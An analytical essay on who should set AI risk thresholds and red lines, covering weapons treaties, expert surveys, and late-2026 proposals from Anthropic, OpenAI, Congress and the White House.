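Supporters of red lines often point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on open problems in risk modelling, say these treaties treat some risks as categorically intolerable, so states prohibit the weapons instead of managing the risks. The treaties suggest that rival governments can agree on a ban even when they agree on little else. A ban also creates a stigma, so a government caught with nerve gas can't defend itself by saying the gas was stored safely.

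The analogy is weaker on what the treaties forbid. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and research, but any country with a large chemical industry still has the ability to make poison gas. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly allows dangerous agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Both treaties are closer to the AI Act's list of banned practices, most of which depend on purpose, than to a ban on a capability.

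A ban on training a model *in order to* design weapons would fit this tradition well, but a ban on any model that *could* help design them would go much further, because the same knowledge of biology helps people develop vaccines. Supporters of a capability ban can reply that a stolen model, unlike a chemical plant, can be copied and sent abroad in an afternoon. That is a good reason to be stricter with AI than with chlorine, but it makes the treaties a less useful precedent.

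An AI treaty could fail without inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation with inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspectors for an AI treaty could count chips in a data centre, but to find out what a model can do, they would need access to it and a reliable test.

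### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the exact lines to the negotiators. Leaving them open made the call easier to sign, since people who disagreed about which abilities to forbid could still agree that some should be forbidden.

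Many countries supported the call, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as gaining traction. But in the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments don't appear close to an agreement.

### Four answers to the question

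**Developers should decide, because they know the models.** They see test results months before anyone else and understand which to trust. They can also change a threshold within days when a test stops working. An outsider with less information might choose a limit that is easy to measure but barely related to danger.

This is a good argument for letting developers measure risk, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company may know better than anyone whether its model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, but that doesn't make it a better judge of whether other people should have to live with that chance.

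Regulators should decide, because the public bears the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing society $20 trillion. The expected cost to society is $20 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would expect to gain $4 billion from the release, even if the model's benefits to everyone else were far too small to justify the risk.

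In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that makers of food and medicines can't be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, not just check whether models have crossed them. They don't count industry associations as independent if the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

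Regulators may lack the staff and knowledge to judge which risks are intolerable, and they are slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Its author, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive of Anthropic and so has a stake in who decides, but the EU's unchanged compute threshold supports his point about slowness. Governments can also use the power to block models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as trade or a quarrel with a company. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

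**States should decide jointly, because harm crosses borders.** A pathogen released in one country can kill people in other countries, including those with strict AI laws. Joint limits would also address AI companies' main excuse for continuing development. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, they would slow or pause only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Governments might be able to provide those conditions, which companies can't provide by themselves.

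It is hard to reach an agreement that is both strict and widely accepted. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the work of many independent research groups. They also noted that the climate panel's need for consensus exposes it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. An AI panel would face pressure from governments that want their own companies to look safe.

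No one should set firm risk thresholds yet, because the evidence is too weak. If even Anthropic wasn't sure how to choose a threshold, a legislature would have little basis for choosing one. A badly placed threshold could keep a useful medical tool off the market or reassure people about a dangerous model that falls just below it. Companies would also train and test their models to stay under any number set in law, which would make that number less informative.

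While regulators wait to set an official limit, developers keep releasing models, and each company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. A provisional limit with a fixed review date seems better than no limit when the harm is irreversible. The case for waiting is stronger when regulators can observe and correct the harm.

### What experts think

Two surveys are often cited in support of taking the decision away from developers. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk. One was to have a third party set clear red lines that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. The share of experts who agreed that this would be effective ranged from 51% to 78% across four areas of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

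The experts judged whether the whole package would work, including the automatic halt, so the 51–78% figure doesn't show how many wanted third parties to set thresholds. They also had to assume that the law required the measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. Support was higher for reporting incidents and sharing security information, at 70–91%. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, compared with 31 in academia and 30 in non-profits.

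Schuett and colleagues asked directly about the decision-maker. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered each question in the table.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
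|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting outer limits | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts gave "companies alone" the lowest rating of all 98 statements. They gave the second highest, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds. They were also keen for outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and for governments to be able to enforce them (1.46). They supported input from academics (1.43) more than input from the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

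The experts were neutral on average (0.00) about whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. They were much more supportive of pausing development and deployment when a model crosses a red line, until it no longer does (1.27). Many experts apparently want some absolute limits but don't trust a probability estimate to trigger them.

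Private-sector respondents were less enthusiastic about outside involvement. They gave a score of 0.5 to requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. About a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so a sample with more developers might have shown less support for outside involvement. The survey also took place before most companies had published their frameworks, let alone weakened them.

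A panel was the only popular option, but also the vaguest. The statement didn't specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed, and the experts might have been divided on either question.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

By late 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits on their own companies, but they wanted different limits. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out draft principles for American legislation. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government would be able to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

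Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait. That is less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, which fits the company's view that it shouldn't slow down alone. Legislation could make a longer delay acceptable to a company by requiring the same of its competitors.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. Large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones, which supports the charge. But the plan's power to block training and its compulsory wait would mostly restrict the few leading companies, including Anthropic, so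 the charge fits those parts less well.

The proposals in Congress are more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues see this as making the Trump administration's current practice official.

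Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of such a law. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that it would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override, and expects this to favour lighter rules.

The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the next limit would then apply. This proposal again uses the conditional meaning of "intolerable", applying it at each limit.

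They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Developers can calculate it with little compute during training, before anyone has tested the model for specific dangers.

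Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

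Kaplan's objections seem to rule out perplexity as the only measure. They don't rule out moving limits, which could use a mixture of tests. But any replacement for perplexity would bring back the problems of capability testing, and developers would still choose the tests.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September, companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but these deadlines don't set a limit on how much risk is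 acceptable.

| Proposal | Who would draw the line | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | Congress for the waiting period, and the government for training that is too risky | The government, by blocking training |
| The three bills in Congress | Congress and a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government, by blocking models |
| OpenAI's moving limits | Developers, by agreement | Developers, unless a government adopts the limits |
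| White House accord | Companies still set their own limits on risk | Nobody directly, though auditors could expose failures |

### What would make a limit legitimate

These proposals mix up three jobs that different people could do: estimating a model's risk, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and checking that the developer has stayed within the limit. Developers are well placed to produce the estimates. Some experts at a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues would require developers to supply a basic risk model, which outside evaluators could challenge with their own information.

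Whoever checks a company must be independent of it. The workshop's participants thought an organisation shouldn't advise a developer and later audit it. An auditor that the developer hires and can replace also has a reason to be lenient, which is a weakness of the White House arrangement. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying whether evaluators could be assigned at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

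Deciding how much risk is acceptable means weighing some people's lives against other people's benefits. Technical knowledge can inform that decision but can't settle it, so it belongs with officials whom the public can remove from office. They can choose between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster without understanding how a model works, provided that experts tell them honestly how uncertain the estimates are and what people would give up under each choice. A panel of the kind the surveyed experts favoured could prepare the options.

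Even an elected legislature represents only some of the people at risk. Congress answers to American voters, but a pandemic that an American model helped to start would also threaten people in Kenya and Indonesia, which both signed the Seoul statement. Those people have no vote on the limits Congress sets. An international agreement could give them a say, though negotiating one might take years, and American limits would protect them too in the meantime.
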